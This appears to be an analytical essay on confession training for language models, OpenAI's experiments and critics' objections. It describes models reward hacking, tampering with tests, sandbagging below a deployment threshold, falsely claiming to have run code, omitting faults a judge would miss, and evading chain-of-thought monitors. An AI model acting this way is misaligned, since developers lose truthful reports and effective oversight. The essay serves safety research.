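
A single reward covers both the answer and the confidence statement, and its honesty term depends only on p, the probability that the answer is right. The expected total reward rises with p, so a better answer always earns more. Confessions, by contrast, cover many kinds of fault, and a fault that is easy to describe may be trivial or serious, so a better answer is not guaranteed to earn a higher total.

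A reward for reporting can make answers worse if it also trains the answer and no task reward balances it. Li and colleagues trained a model to answer correctly, then continued training it on the confidence reward alone. Its confidence reward rose while its responses became much shorter. When asked to solve a fully specified vector problem, it replied that it needed more context and stated a confidence of 0.003. A model that always declines to answer can predict its success rate almost perfectly, because the rate is zero. A reward for confessions could similarly train a model to hand in poor work because it can describe the faults accurately.

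When both rewards are present, the evidence is more mixed. Li and colleagues compared separate rewards with applying both rewards to the whole response. Accuracy was almost the same on coding and factual questions, but in mathematics it was 49.9% with separate rewards and 52.8% when both applied to the whole response. The training data covered only mathematics, and separate rewards gave better confidence statements in other subjects. On coding problems, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy was 0.15 with separate rewards and 0.23 when both applied to the whole response.

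Ma and colleagues found a clearer advantage in accuracy. Across five mathematics benchmarks, their separated method matched the accuracy of a model trained only to be correct and beat RLCR by 4.3%. They argue that when a model is overconfident, improving its accuracy and improving its confidence statements require opposing changes to its parameters.

These results suggest that adding rewards can do harm, but how much depends on the task and the method. They are also only indirect evidence about confessions. A program can check a confidence statement against the correct answer, but the judge of a confession has no such answer to check against. Also, neither study gave the models a hack that would be easy to confess.

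### What the answer and the confession still share

Separate grading keeps the scores apart and determines which tokens each score applies to. But the same model weights produce both the answer and the confession, so an update aimed at one can still change how the model writes the other.

They also share a context, so when the agent writes its confession, it can read the railway problem, its own chain of thought and the function it handed in. It can also draw on the activations from its earlier work through attention, the mechanism a language model uses to access information from earlier tokens. Barak and colleagues think this may give the model some insight into its own conduct that an outside monitor would lack, including reasoning it never put into words. They have not yet measured the benefit. As one test, they propose comparing a model's confessions about its own answers with its confessions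 about another model's answers.

*Split Personality Training* (2026) describes a design that also separates the weights. The honest reporter is contained in a LoRA adapter, a small set of additional parameters. The adapter is off while the main model writes its answer and on for the report, so training the adapter cannot change how the main model answers.

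## When does an honest admission earn more than a denial?

With separate grading, admitting a hack doesn't lower the agent's task reward. But the agent still has a reason to deny the hack if the judge gives false denials a higher honesty reward than true admissions. Barak and colleagues argue that telling the truth is the easiest way to earn the honesty reward, so training should lead to it even if the judge can sometimes be fooled.

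### The acceptance condition

In the coding problem described earlier, a genuine solution has a 10% chance of passing and a hack has a 50% chance of fooling the grader, so hacking is the better policy. Suppose the judge of the confession is just as easy to fool and accepts a false denial half the time. The agent then does better by admitting the hack as long as the judge accepts a true admission more than half the time.

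| | Honest option succeeds | Dishonest option succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| **Main answer** | 10% (a genuine solution passes) | 50% (a hack fools the grader) |
| **Confession** | more than 50%, if the judge can follow a true admission | 50% (a false denial fools the judge) |

The 10% doesn't affect the second row, because the agent doesn't have to solve the problem to report that it didn't.

More generally, write a for the chance that the judge accepts a true admission, and d for the chance that it accepts a report that denies or omits the same fault. If an accepted report earns 1 and a rejected one earns 0, honesty pays better whenever

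a > d

An honest admission earns more on average than a denial when the judge accepts admissions at a higher rate than denials, regardless of its overall accuracy. A poor judge that accepts 55% of admissions and 50% of denials still rewards honesty. A judge that rejects 90% of denials rewards lying if it accepts only 8% of admissions, because it still accepts 10% of denials.

The model learns to admit hacks faster when the gap between the judge's acceptance rates for admissions and denials is larger. Suppose half of a large group of reports admit the hack and half deny it. Under the group comparison, the average weight of an admission is about +0.05 if the judge accepts 55% of admissions and 50% of denials, and about +0.5 if it accepts 95% of admissions and 50% of denials. With the smaller gap, individual updates will often favor denials by chance.

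### Why an admission is easier to produce and check

One reason Barak and colleagues give for expecting the judge to accept most true admissions is that they are easy to write. The agent could not write a general route-finder in most of its attempts, but it can describe what it did instead by quoting the table of ten routes from its own function.

The judge can also check one admitted fault more easily than it can search the whole answer for faults. If it can run code, it can call the function on one untested pair of stations and confirm that it returns the meaningless default. A map with 300 stations has 44,850 pairs, and the tests cover ten of them.

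The confession format also makes an outright lie harder to write. The agent has to give reasons for each objective it claims to have met, so to deny the fault it must explain how a table with ten entries can find a route between any two stations. That explanation gives the judge a specific falsehood to check. The agent can leave a fault out without inventing anything, as long as the list of objectives still looks complete. The argument is therefore much stronger against false statements than against omissions.

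It also assumes that the model knows what it did wrong. Barak and colleagues found that models fail to confess more often when they were confused about the task than when they misbehaved on purpose. In their replies to readers, they agreed that confessions are currently better at revealing what a model did than why. Finding the reason generally requires running the same prompt again without the suspected motive, and a judge that sees only one confession has no second run to compare.

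### Subtle tampering

The reader who objected that a model could confess minor faults and leave out its tampering also illustrated the objection with numbers. Suppose the agent has tampered with the tests in a way that is hard to spot, such as editing a shared file that the tests use to compare routes, so that a route slightly longer than the shortest counts as correct. Suppose also that the judge has a 0.1% chance of noticing this unaided. If the agent explains the tampering, the judge has a 5% chance of failing to understand and marking the report as inaccurate or ambiguous.

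A report that lists a few small faults and omits the tampering then scores 0.999 on average, while a report that explains the tampering scores 0.95. The omission scores higher even though the judge understands the true explanation 95% of the time. The acceptance condition requires the judge to be more likely to notice a hidden fault than to misread an honest account of it. To meet that condition here, the judge's chance of noticing would have to rise fiftyfold, or its chance of misreading would have to fall below 0.1%.

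Even a gap of 0.049 can affect training. In a group of eight reports, where four explain the tampering and four omit it, the judge accepts all eight about 81% of the time. Every weight is then zero, and the agent learns nothing. In most of the remaining groups, the judge wrongly rejects one admission, which gets a weight of about −2.6, while the other seven reports get about +0.4 each. Over many groups, the agent gradually learns to omit the tampering.

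The same reader also worried that training might never teach a model to make confessions of a kind no human would have written. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only the reports that a model produces. If one report in a thousand explains this sort of tampering, fewer than 1% of groups of eight reports will contain an example, so training will rarely reward the model for admitting it.

### A bonus for serious admissions

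The reader suggested fixing this with a large bonus based on how bad the worst accurately confessed fault is. Rewarding completeness alone would not have this effect, because a judge that has noticed nothing wrong already gives the report full marks for completeness. The bonus would have to be big enough to make up for the risk that the judge misunderstands. The reader thought this would probably work for faults that the judge has more than a 20% chance of understanding. That should cover most flagrant hacks, though perhaps not sandbagging on tasks with no clear right answer.

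The thread does not work out how large the bonus would have to be, so the formula and figures that follow are an independent calculation from the reader's assumptions. Suppose that an accepted admission of tampering earns 1 plus a bonus B, while small faults earn no bonus. Write q for the chance that the judge notices the tampering unaided. Admitting it earns a × (1 + B) on average and hiding it earns 1 − q, so admission pays better when

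B > (1 − q) ÷ a − 1

With the reader's figures, this comes to about 0.05, a modest bonus. If the judge understands the explanation only 20% of the time, the bonus has to exceed about 4.

A large bonus also gives an agent that has done nothing seriously wrong an incentive to invent a fault. Its honest report earns 1, assuming the judge accepts it. With a bonus of 4, an invented fault earns 5 if the judge accepts it, so inventing faults earns more on average than reporting honestly once the judge accepts more than 20% of them.

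| Chance that the judge understands a true admission | Smallest bonus that makes admission pay | Inventing a serious fault pays if the judge believes more than |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.05 | 95% of inventions |
| 50% | 1 | 50% |
| 20% | 4 | 20% |
| 5% | 19 | 5% |

The smallest sufficient bonus B is almost exactly 1 ÷ a − 1. Inventing an admission raises the expected reward once the judge believes it more often than 1 ÷ (1 + B), which at that bonus is about a, so the first and last columns match. With the bonus, the judge no longer has to catch silence, but it must accept true admissions more often than invented ones. That should be manageable for a hack like the stored routes, since an agent that invents one has no table to quote. It is much more doubtful when the judge can follow a true explanation only one time in five, because an obscure one may be hard to tell from an invention.

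The judge would also have to rate how serious each fault is, so an agent could gain by exaggerating a trivial fault. But the bonus would not directly reward worse misbehavior, since the honesty reward never applies to the answer's tokens.

### Heavier penalties and a stronger judge

Barak and colleagues responded to the objection by penalising omissions heavily, and they explored giving the judge more computing time than the model it grades. The same kind of calculation shows how these two measures interact. Suppose that an omission the judge catches scores −P instead of 0. Silence then earns (1 − q) − qP on average.

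| Judge notices the tampering | Judge misreads a true explanation | Penalty needed to make admission pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | more than 49 |
| 1% | 5% | more than 4 |
| 1% | 2% | more than 1 |
| more than 5% | 5% | none |

Raising the honesty penalty favours admission because it falls only on concealment, whereas a penalty under the combined reward falls on admitted and detected hacks alike and so never makes admission the better choice. But an honesty penalty of 49 would also hurt agents with nothing to hide. If the judge wrongly accused 2% of clean reports of leaving something out, a clean report would earn nothing on average, and the agent would gain by inventing a fault if there were any chance the judge would believe it. With a penalty of 4 and the same rate of false accusations, a clean report would still earn 0.9 on average.

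Improving the judge therefore looks like the better option. If more computing time raised its chance of detecting the tampering from 0.1% to 1%, the necessary penalty would fall from 49 to 4. In later comments on using models to monitor other models, Barak suggests running several copies of a monitor and varying some of their prompts. If 52 copies each had an independent 0.1% chance of detecting the tampering, at least one would detect it just over 5% of the time. That estimate is optimistic, because copies of a model are likely to miss the same tricks. Each extra copy can also raise false alarms.

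Barak adds that copies of a model can check each other because current models basically do the task in their prompt. If models had an agenda that persisted across prompts, he writes, a hundred monitors and the agent they were watching could all collude over what to report.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

Several critics in the thread thought confessions face an older problem. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show. A planning program uses these predictions to search for actions whose results look good. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras so that they show happy people whatever is really happening. To predict the picture correctly, the model may have to represent the tampering. This knowledge is latent, meaning the model uses it internally without stating it, and the problem is to train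 the model to report it.

Latent knowledge can be quite ordinary. For example, a video model may work out the positions and velocities of objects because this helps it predict the next frame. Christiano gives this example in the abstract of a talk, which Gerlach posted as *Eliciting latent knowledge*. Christiano argues that extracting such knowledge would go much of the way towards making powerful AI safe to deploy, even if it worked only when there is little doubt about what the model knows.

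A model can earn a good honesty score either by reporting what it knows or by predicting what a human checker would conclude from the evidence the checker can see, and reporting that. The two reports are the same whenever the checker's conclusion is right, but when the checker would be fooled, the second approach produces a false report that the checker accepts.

One critic accepted the argument from ease for today's models but did not expect it to hold for long. The critic worried that a model could do something a human would hardly notice, then report what a human would have said after looking at the easily measured signs. It might do this because it is scheming, or because earlier training taught it to write what humans would write. A report that everything is fine, or that some minor fault is the worst thing in the record, is as hard to check as the original work. The critic still expected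 confessions to be powerful against flagrant hacks in the near term, but not to help much with systems far more capable than people. Another critic, more harshly, called the proposal mostly a rediscovery of the starting point of a contest on latent knowledge held four years earlier.

A reader who defended the idea doubted that training works the way these critics assume. Language models learn from very noisy human ratings and still do well on many tasks. The reader argued that training mostly strengthens characters the model already learned to imitate from existing text, and that one of these might honestly report everything it has done. If that character became dominant, some mistaken rewards would not replace it.

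The critic replied that the checker's mistakes are biased, so they add up over many examples instead of cancelling as random errors tend to. Any true report that earns a reward would also have earned it as a prediction of the checker's view, but some true reports lose the reward because the checker misunderstands them. The critic compared this to a model learning to give relationship advice from ratings on a web forum. Good advice might earn a reward 80% of the time, but a perfect imitation of the forum's users would earn it every time, so the model learns to imitate them.

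The outcome could then depend on which habit is stronger when confession training begins, and the same critic saw arguments both ways. Developers already reward good behaviour in general, which includes honesty. But models almost never have to describe their own internal states in ordinary training, and most early training consists of predicting human text.

Barak and colleagues replied that the second habit works only if the model can predict what the judge will accept. A model that could predict this perfectly might well learn to say whatever it could get away with. A model that sometimes guesses wrong is safer admitting the fault, because it can support the admission with evidence, and the judge is then very unlikely to reject it. The judge may also have more computing time than the model, which makes the judge harder to predict. Another reader suggested varying the training situations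 so that the model never knows exactly how the checkers will evaluate it.

This reply is reasonable, but imperfect prediction alone doesn't make admission the better choice. Suppose the model hides only the faults it expects the judge to miss, and is wrong about 1% of them. Hiding them earns 0.99 on average. If the judge misreads 5% of true explanations, admitting them earns 0.95, so the model still gains by hiding them. The reply holds if the judge almost never misreads an admission, which is plausible for a table of stored routes but much less plausible for the subtle tampering in the counterexample. Neither side in the thread offered measurements for subtle tampering.

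OpenAI's experiment with a weak judge, described in the next section, is some evidence on the first kind, because the confessions became more accurate even though the judge was bad at counting words. But a careful person can count words too, so the result doesn't show whether the model was reporting what it knew or predicting what a careful person would find.

Some defenders thought the critics were setting too high a bar. The original work on latent knowledge sought a method that would succeed even in the worst case, but one reader pointed out that a method could fall short of that and still be useful, for example with systems of roughly human ability. A forum moderator expected confessions to help current models where solutions are easy to verify, but was not very optimistic about more capable models on harder problems. Barak and colleagues replied that they had already used GPT-5, which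 they called a pretty smart model, in areas where the grader had no ground truth, though they agreed that the question needs more study. Their reply answers only part of the concern, because a grader without ground truth can still check an admission it understands, while the moderator was asking about work that is hard to check at all.

Another response to the problem is to look for the knowledge inside the model instead of asking for it. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* describes models that researchers trained to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Simple classifiers that read the models' activations could usually recover what a model still knew, even when it wrote something false. However, the researchers had planted the errors themselves, so they knew the right answers when they tested the classifiers. A developer looking for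 unknown tampering would not have that advantage.

### Planted cheats

One reader proposed giving developers that advantage during training. Developers would build tasks with subtle opportunities to cheat that they already knew about, and reward the model for reporting the cheats it used. The judge would know what to look for, even if a cheat was hard for others to spot. The reader hoped the model would learn to volunteer anything people would regard as breaking the spirit of their instructions, including cheats the developers hadn't planned for.

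The reader's proposal has no numbers, but the counterexample's numbers can be used to estimate how much planting it would take. Assume that the judge always catches silence about a planted cheat and always accepts an admission of it. For an unplanted cheat, silence still earns 0.999 and admission 0.95. If the model cannot tell planted cheats from unplanted ones, admission earns more on average once about 5% of the subtle cheats it uses are planted. If the judge understands only 20% of explanations of unplanted cheats, the planted share has to reach about 44%.

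If the model can tell planted cheats from its other cheats, its best policy is to admit the planted ones and stay silent about the rest, however many the developers plant. This was the main objection in the thread. The critic who raised it thought this was plausibly a big problem with a model that schemes competently, but was unsure how much it would matter for ordinary failures. Honesty about planted cheats might generalize widely, as instruction-following does, or the model might learn to be honest only in situations that look like tests, which is also a risk with honeypots.

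Planting opportunities to cheat also has practical limits. The model has to cheat, since otherwise it has nothing to confess. For rare and serious misconduct, the commenter who raised the counterexample suggested that developers might have to train on records of misbehaviour that the model did not produce, but the model would then be confessing to actions it has no memory of choosing. Developers also can't plant a cheat they haven't thought of, and the same commenter worried that a much more capable model might find ways to tamper that no human would ever think of.

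### Repeated confessions

Another proposal, from a reader, was for developers to request a series of confessions, each covering anything the previous one left out. The reader asked what properties a model would need for this to make the chance of undetected misalignment arbitrarily small.

Repeated requests would uncover most hidden faults if the rounds were independent. If each request revealed a hidden fault half the time, regardless of earlier rounds, only about 3% of faults would remain hidden after five requests. Independence might roughly hold for faults the model had overlooked, but it would not hold for faults the model had learned to leave out, because the same model faces the same judge in every round. If silence earns 0.999 and admission earns 0.95, the model has as much reason to stay silent in the fifth round as in the first.

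Each round of confession would also need to be graded separately. An admission in the second confession proves that the first was incomplete, and if the developers then lowered the first confession's reward, the agent would have a reason not to admit anything new. Combining the rewards for the main answer and the confession creates the same problem. An agent that has already confessed everything can only keep replying that there is nothing more, which is hard for the judge to verify. If the judge treats that reply as suspicious, it encourages the agent to make something up.

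The same reader also described an adversarial version. Developers would train one model to confess honestly and another to write deceptive confessions, and a third model would try to tell them apart. If the third model kept judging the honest model's confessions to be dishonest, people would examine those confessions by hand. The reader noted that this begins to resemble debate, a proposed safety method in which two models argue before a judge, and expected many criticisms of debate to apply here too. Still, the deceptive model would provide known examples of concealment. Practice on those might raise the chance of noticing tampering well above 0.1%, at least for the kinds of tampering that the deceptive model learns to hide.

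## What happened when OpenAI trained a model to confess?

In December 2025, OpenAI published its first results from the procedure described above. Its researchers had trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking, then a frontier reasoning model, to write confessions. They used relatively little computation and data, and OpenAI describes the work as a proof of concept.

The researchers then tested the model on tasks unlike those in its training, designed to provoke reward hacking, disobeying instructions, hallucination (confident false statements) and scheming (pursuing a hidden aim while appearing to cooperate). Unfamiliar tasks are a harder test because a model could do well on familiar ones by learning which faults the training judge usually checks for. OpenAI reports that when the model misbehaved on these tests, it was very likely to confess, even when its main answer hid the misbehaviour.

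### What the 4.4% figure counts

Averaged over the tests, the chance of a false negative was 4.4%. OpenAI counts a false negative when the model fails to comply with its instructions and then does not confess. The 4.4% is therefore a share of all cases, including those in which the model did nothing wrong. It does not mean that the model hid 4.4% of its misdeeds. To find that share, one has to divide by how often the model misbehaved:

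share of misdeeds left unconfessed = false negatives as a share of all cases ÷ share of cases with misbehaviour

At a false-negative rate of 4.4%, 44 of every 1,000 cases contain a misdeed that the model did not confess. How bad that is depends on the total number of misdeeds. The rates of misbehaviour below are hypothetical.

| Share of cases with misbehaviour | Misdeeds per 1,000 cases | Share of misdeeds left unconfessed |
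|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 44% |
| 25% | 250 | 18% |
| 50% | 500 | 9% |
| 80% | 800 | 5.5% |

The researchers wanted these tests to provoke misbehaviour, so a very low rate is less likely, but we can't tell from the average alone which row is closest to the truth.

Averaging over several tests can also hide a complete failure on one of them. Suppose the model misbehaves in 2% of cases in one test and never confesses, while in another it misbehaves in 60% of cases and confesses in 90% of those. As shares of all cases, the false-negative rates are 2% and 6%, for an average of 4%. The first test has the lower rate, even though the model never confessed in it.

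A low false-negative rate can therefore come from good behaviour as well as from honest reporting. This makes the 4.4% a poor guide to ordinary use, where the rate will be lower if the model misbehaves less often, even if it is no more honest. The figure also doesn't show how much of the honesty came from the training, because that depends on what the model would have admitted without it.

### Why the model failed to confess

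OpenAI also examined the misses and found that almost all of them occurred when the model was confused, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because it had not realised that it had made a mistake. By the definitions given earlier, such a miss is not a lie.

This finding fits the argument that admitting a known fault is easy. It also means a confession is least reliable about faults the model hasn't detected, which may be the ones a user most needs to hear about. The user can't tell whether the model left a bug out of its report through confusion or on purpose.

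Confusion and selective omission can look the same to a researcher too. A model that had learned to leave out whatever the judge tends to overlook would also write plausible reports with a fault missing. OpenAI's finding is good evidence that the model was not lying crudely, for example by flatly denying a hack it had just planned. It is weaker evidence against selective omission, because a researcher has to infer from the text that a model was confused.

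### One weak judge for answers and confessions

The experiment that produced the chef's letter directly tested the argument from ease. Barak and colleagues trained a model on tasks that fixed the number of words in each sentence. One weaker OpenAI model, which was bad at counting, judged both the answers and the confessions. A stronger evaluator measured how often the answers actually met the limits.

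The model learned to fool the judge in its answers. In some of the cases where it missed the word counts, it added false labels, as it did in the letter. As training went on, the weak judge rated the answers as more accurate, while their true accuracy, as measured by the stronger evaluator, fell.

The confessions, by contrast, became more honest, even though the same poor judge rewarded them. The model eventually confessed to nearly 100% of its failures.

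The model could instead have cited the false labels as proof that it had complied, since they were still in the answer when the judge graded the confession. Barak and colleagues attribute its honesty to the truth being easy to state and check. A judge that miscounts over a whole letter may still count correctly in the one sentence that a confession points out, so it probably accepted true admissions more often than denials.

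A model that confessed to failure every time would also reach 100%, so the confessions must also be checked in cases where the model did comply. Barak and colleagues report that the confessions were highly accurate in those cases too, and somewhat more accurate than the judge's verdicts on the answers. It is therefore unlikely that the model reached 100% by always confessing.

The experiment also illustrates how confessions can help developers monitor a model. A developer who watched only the weak judge's scores would have thought the answers were improving. The confessions did not stop the model from hacking, but they would have revealed it.

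The result covers one kind of fault, which anyone can see in the answer and check by counting. It doesn't cover the subtle tampering discussed in the previous section.

### Confessions without a chain of thought

OpenAI also tested confessions about answers the model produced without a chain of thought, and found that they remained effective. The company takes this as a sign that honest confession does not depend on legible reasoning and might also work for future kinds of models.

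The result shows that confessions can work without written reasoning, but it doesn't show that the model has any special insight into what it did. The model might draw on activations from its earlier work, or it might find the problem by rereading its answer, as an outside reader could. A wrong word count or a table of stored routes, for example, is visible in the answer.

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) provides evidence on this point from a related method. The researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model, an additional role called an observer. The observer answers questions about what the assistant (the role that talks to the user) has done or would do, and its training rewards only accuracy. It shares the assistant's weights and activations. The researchers checked many of the observer's answers against fresh samples of the assistant's behaviour, whereas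 OpenAI's judge has no ground-truth labels.

They then compared methods of detecting sycophancy, lies under pressure, reward hacking and similar behaviour. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a method gives a random case of the behaviour a higher suspicion score than a random case without it. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1.

| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Trained observer in the same model | 0.907 |
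| Same training applied to the assistant itself | 0.877 |
| General honesty training | 0.864 |
| Outside model reading the transcript | 0.828 |
| Model trained to read the assistant's activations | 0.796 |
| Untrained assistant, asked directly | 0.776 |
| Two larger outside models trained on the observer's data | 0.684 and 0.647 |

The last row is the most relevant to the question of insight. Those two models learned from the same examples but did not share the assistant's weights, and they did much worse. The researchers conclude that access to the assistant's own computation helps, as Barak and colleagues had suspected about confessions.

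The size of the gap is harder to interpret. An outside model without this training scored 0.828, well above both trained ones, so lack of access may not be the only reason the trained models did badly. The observer also lost much of its advantage when it reasoned before answering, averaging 0.823, roughly level with an outside monitor that reasoned too. The reward-hacking test contained only 40 cases. The comparison also did not include confession training, so it cannot show which of the two methods works better.

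Even so, the observer detected most of the behaviour in these tests, although the assistant's transcripts contained no reasoning. In one example, the assistant claimed to have run code it had never run. It repeated the claim when the user asked about it, but the observer reported the truth.

### The follow-up of January 2026

Readers of OpenAI's paper asked how much difference the training had made. Barak and colleagues responded by comparing the model's confessions before and after a newer, somewhat improved training run.

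They again used tests unlike the training data. Each test had its own definition of bad behaviour, which a separate judge model used to sort every confession into one of the five categories mentioned earlier. Which categories count as good depends on whether the model misbehaved.

| What the confession contains | Good if the model misbehaved? | Good if it did not? |
|---|---|---|
| Names the behaviour as the reason an objective failed | Yes | No |
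| Admits the behaviour, but only elsewhere, such as under "uncertainties" | No | No |
| Discusses the behaviour but is unsure whether it occurred | No | No |
| Does not mention the behaviour | No | Yes |
| Denies the behaviour | No | Yes |

By this strict standard, an agent that mentioned its stored routes only under "uncertainties" would fall into the second category and miss the top mark, even though an attentive user would learn of the hack.

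The analysis also separates cases with misbehaviour from those without, which avoids the difficulty with the 4.4% figure. Training changed little in cases where the model had not misbehaved. Before training, the model already usually denied the behaviour or did not mention it, and both responses are correct.

When the model had misbehaved, training made its confessions much more likely to name the behaviour as the reason an objective had failed. The clearest change was a drop in confessions that expressed uncertainty about whether the behaviour had occurred. Some of the gain therefore came from the model clearly admitting behaviour it would have discussed anyway, rather than disclosing something new. A clear admission would still be far more useful to a developer sorting thousands of reports.

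The results varied a good deal between tests. Most of them followed the overall pattern, but the test for sandbagging went the other way.

### The sandbagging regression

In the sandbagging test, where a score above 50% rules out deployment, the share of confessions in the top category fell after training.

Barak and colleagues reviewed these cases by hand and described most of the apparent false negatives as borderline. The model admitted submitting wrong answers but did not say it had done so to stay below the threshold.

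A reader of the post found this more worrying than the explanation suggests. The reader said earlier work had established that the threshold drives the behaviour. When researchers changed the prompt to isolate the cause, the wrong answers depended on the consequences for deployment, no matter how many harmless reasons the chain of thought contained. At least one earlier OpenAI model, o3, explicitly considered such reasons. The reader argued that on almost any other test, researchers could attribute a model's failure to state its motive to honest confusion, but here they knew the motive, and training had made the model less likely to state it.

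The reader also pointed out that confession training had done worse than no training on this test, and worried that if the pattern held more widely, training might make models franker about reward hacking but less likely to reveal other kinds of misalignment. Developers have a commercial reason to study reward hacking because it gets in the way of building capable models. They would have less reason to notice that the other kinds had become harder to detect.

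In reply, Barak and colleagues repeated that confessions are better at revealing what a model did than why, and added that a model may not know all the factors that influenced it. They also said the result can depend on how bad behaviour is defined. A model that admits its wrong answers has confessed if bad behaviour means answering at most five questions correctly, but has left out the essential part if it means doing so to avoid a block on deployment. They agreed that the regression deserved study and said they were doing more work before deploying confessions.

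The definition explains why the judge marked these confessions down, but not the decline, because the same definition applied before and after training. With a broader definition, the chart might show no decline, but the model would still be stating its motive less often.

The acceptance condition from the previous section suggests one possible cause of the regression. The judge in training does not see the chain of thought, so it can check whether an answer is wrong far more easily than why the model gave it. If the judge rejects true statements about motives more often than reports that omit them, training will teach the model to omit them. This is a conjecture, but developers could test it by showing the judge the chain of thought and seeing whether the regression goes away.

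### Confessions compared with monitoring the chain of thought

Barak and colleagues regard confessions and chain-of-thought monitoring as complementary. Training pushes the model to be honest in its confessions but not in its chain of thought, whose content depends on what helps the model with its task.

A confession also has a fixed structure. Barak and colleagues warn that a model might answer every question honestly and still not reveal a problem that nobody knew to ask about. For example, the coding agent might notice a stranger's password in a log file and consider using it. A monitor that reads the chain of thought could spot this, but the confession might list only the objectives for the railway function.

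Barak and colleagues made a first attempt to compare the two methods by giving a monitor the confession, either in place of the chain of thought or along with it. They scored the monitor with g-mean², which is usually the share of positive cases it catches multiplied by the share of negative cases it correctly clears. A monitor that gets 90% of each right scores 0.81, while one that flags everything scores zero.

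In many cases the monitor did worse with confessions than with the chain of thought, though in some cases confessions improved its score. Many of the tests were about whether a hint or a bias had influenced the answer, which is not necessarily wrongdoing that a model would confess. These tests again concern why the model answered as it did, so the weak results are consistent with the sandbagging regression. Barak and colleagues think reward hacking would make a fairer comparison.

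*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) has since tested chain-of-thought monitoring in that setting. The researchers trained models, including OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, on flawed rewards and had another model monitor their reasoning. The monitor did not score above 0.31 on any combination of model and task. It mostly failed by missing hacks, because the reasoning seemed to follow the intended goal. It did better when the chain of thought was long and contained a draft of the final output. On one task, a stronger monitor caught no more hacks than a weaker one, because the reasoning rarely mentioned the bias the reward had encouraged. An alternative to monitoring may be more useful in cases like these than the January results imply, though the study did not test confessions.

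### Why an alternative matters more after GPT-6 Astra

The case for a second source of evidence became stronger in September 2026, when OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* reported a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can detect misbehaviour from the model's chain of thought, compared with earlier models. Astra was less likely to write down incriminating information and better able to control what its reasoning contained. In one test, just learning that a monitor was present could lead it to shorten its chain of thought disproportionately, which occasionally let it escape detection.

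Astra can also do much more without any chain of thought. Work by the UK's AI Security Institute suggests that the tasks it can manage this way may have become about ten times longer. When a model writes no reasoning, a monitor can examine only its actions. OpenAI expects actions alone to reveal many kinds of severe, destructive misbehaviour, but not deliberate underperformance, which can look like a lack of ability.

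OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides meaningful reasoning inside ordinary, unrelated text. Its *Safety overview* (2026) also cautions that the findings on evasion come largely from tests in which the model was told to evade its monitors. It reports that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but concludes that developers need ways to audit a model besides reading its chain of thought.

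Confessions are an obvious candidate because they still worked on answers without a chain of thought. However, that result comes from GPT-5 Thinking, and Astra can do far more without writing its reasoning down. Confessions are also poorly suited to detecting sandbagging, which they and the monitors may both miss. When instructed to, Astra could underperform without alerting monitors built to detect sandbagging, and sandbagging is the only behaviour for which the January follow-up reported that confession training made admissions less complete.

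Asking the model is no substitute either. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task and found that it falsified data labels in only 17 of 10,000 runs. But according to the system card, the model sometimes repeated its false claims or withheld corrections when a human asked follow-up questions.

Another reader of the January post argued that if a model of this kind knows enough about its situation to keep incriminating hints out of its chain of thought, it should be just as careful in its confession. Barak and colleagues answered that training might make honesty in confessions a reflex. They compared it to training a model to put an exclamation mark after every "apple", which even a far more intelligent model could not avoid doing. But a judge can always check for the exclamation mark, whereas it often cannot check what a model says about its motives.

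## Did such training make models more honest or only more thorough?

Two coding agents might both submit the table of ten stored routes and leave it out of their confessions, one because hiding it scores better and the other because it wrote a hasty report. Training that makes reports longer and more careful would fix the hasty report but might do nothing about the concealment. The improvement OpenAI measured after training GPT-5 Thinking to confess could therefore reflect greater honesty or only greater thoroughness.

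Sam Marks, whose research group at Anthropic also studies self-report training, raised this problem in December 2025. Gabe Wu and Boaz Barak, two of the OpenAI researchers, replied publicly.

### Two ways to get an honest report

Marks distinguished two ways self-report training could work. It could correct dishonesty, teaching a model that would have lied about its conduct to tell the truth. Or it could create an honest-only channel, a marked part of the output that developers never train under pressure to deceive. A model with such a channel might still lie in its ordinary answers while telling the truth in the marked part.

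The channel works only if the model uses its knowledge there without its dishonest habits. Marks thought this was possible because the chain of thought often seems to work that way. Models have openly written there that they are about to hack a test, apparently because they had nothing to gain by hiding the plan. When a reader asked whether the model's usual character also leaks into its chain of thought, Marks agreed that recent results suggested that it does. In one, race and gender affected models' hiring decisions although the chain of thought never mentioned either. GPT-6 Astra's greater control over what its reasoning contains further weakens the comparison between the channel and the chain of thought.

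Training can correct dishonesty only if the model would otherwise have lied. Marks gave the example of training a model to answer that elephants are larger than mice. A model that already gives this answer learns nothing about honesty from the training, so there is no reason to expect it to become more honest elsewhere.

### Was there any dishonesty to remove?

Marks doubted that OpenAI's training met this condition. OpenAI had requested confessions across its ordinary training tasks, and nothing in those tasks specifically rewarded a false confession. The untrained model already confessed fairly well in the tests, and the trained one did slightly better. Marks asked for an analysis of the untrained model's errors, like the one OpenAI had done for the trained model, to see whether the untrained model had been hiding anything.

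Wu reported that the OpenAI researchers had run this analysis and found no case of intentional omission. Barak agreed that GPT-5 Thinking confessed quite well without training, and that the tests were chosen to provoke bad behaviour in the main answer, not dishonesty in the confession. Since the researchers had found no deliberate concealment before training either, its absence afterwards is little evidence of what the training achieved.

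Something did improve, however, and Marks first suspected that the model had only learned to write confessions that its judge would score highly. Wu answered that the tests used a different judge prompt. In training, the judge scored a confession's overall accuracy, while in testing it checked something narrower, such as whether the confession indicated that the model had answered problems incorrectly. Marks withdrew the suggestion and rewrote that part of his critique. But under the narrower check, a model could pass the sandbagging test by admitting its wrong answers without saying that it gave them on purpose.

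Wu also conceded that the model might have learned to write longer confessions because the training judge tended to prefer them. A longer confession contains more sentences that a judge could read as an admission. If length explained the gain, admissions should also have become more common when the model had done nothing wrong. Wu said that they had, slightly, in some of the tests, a result that OpenAI had left out of its paper.

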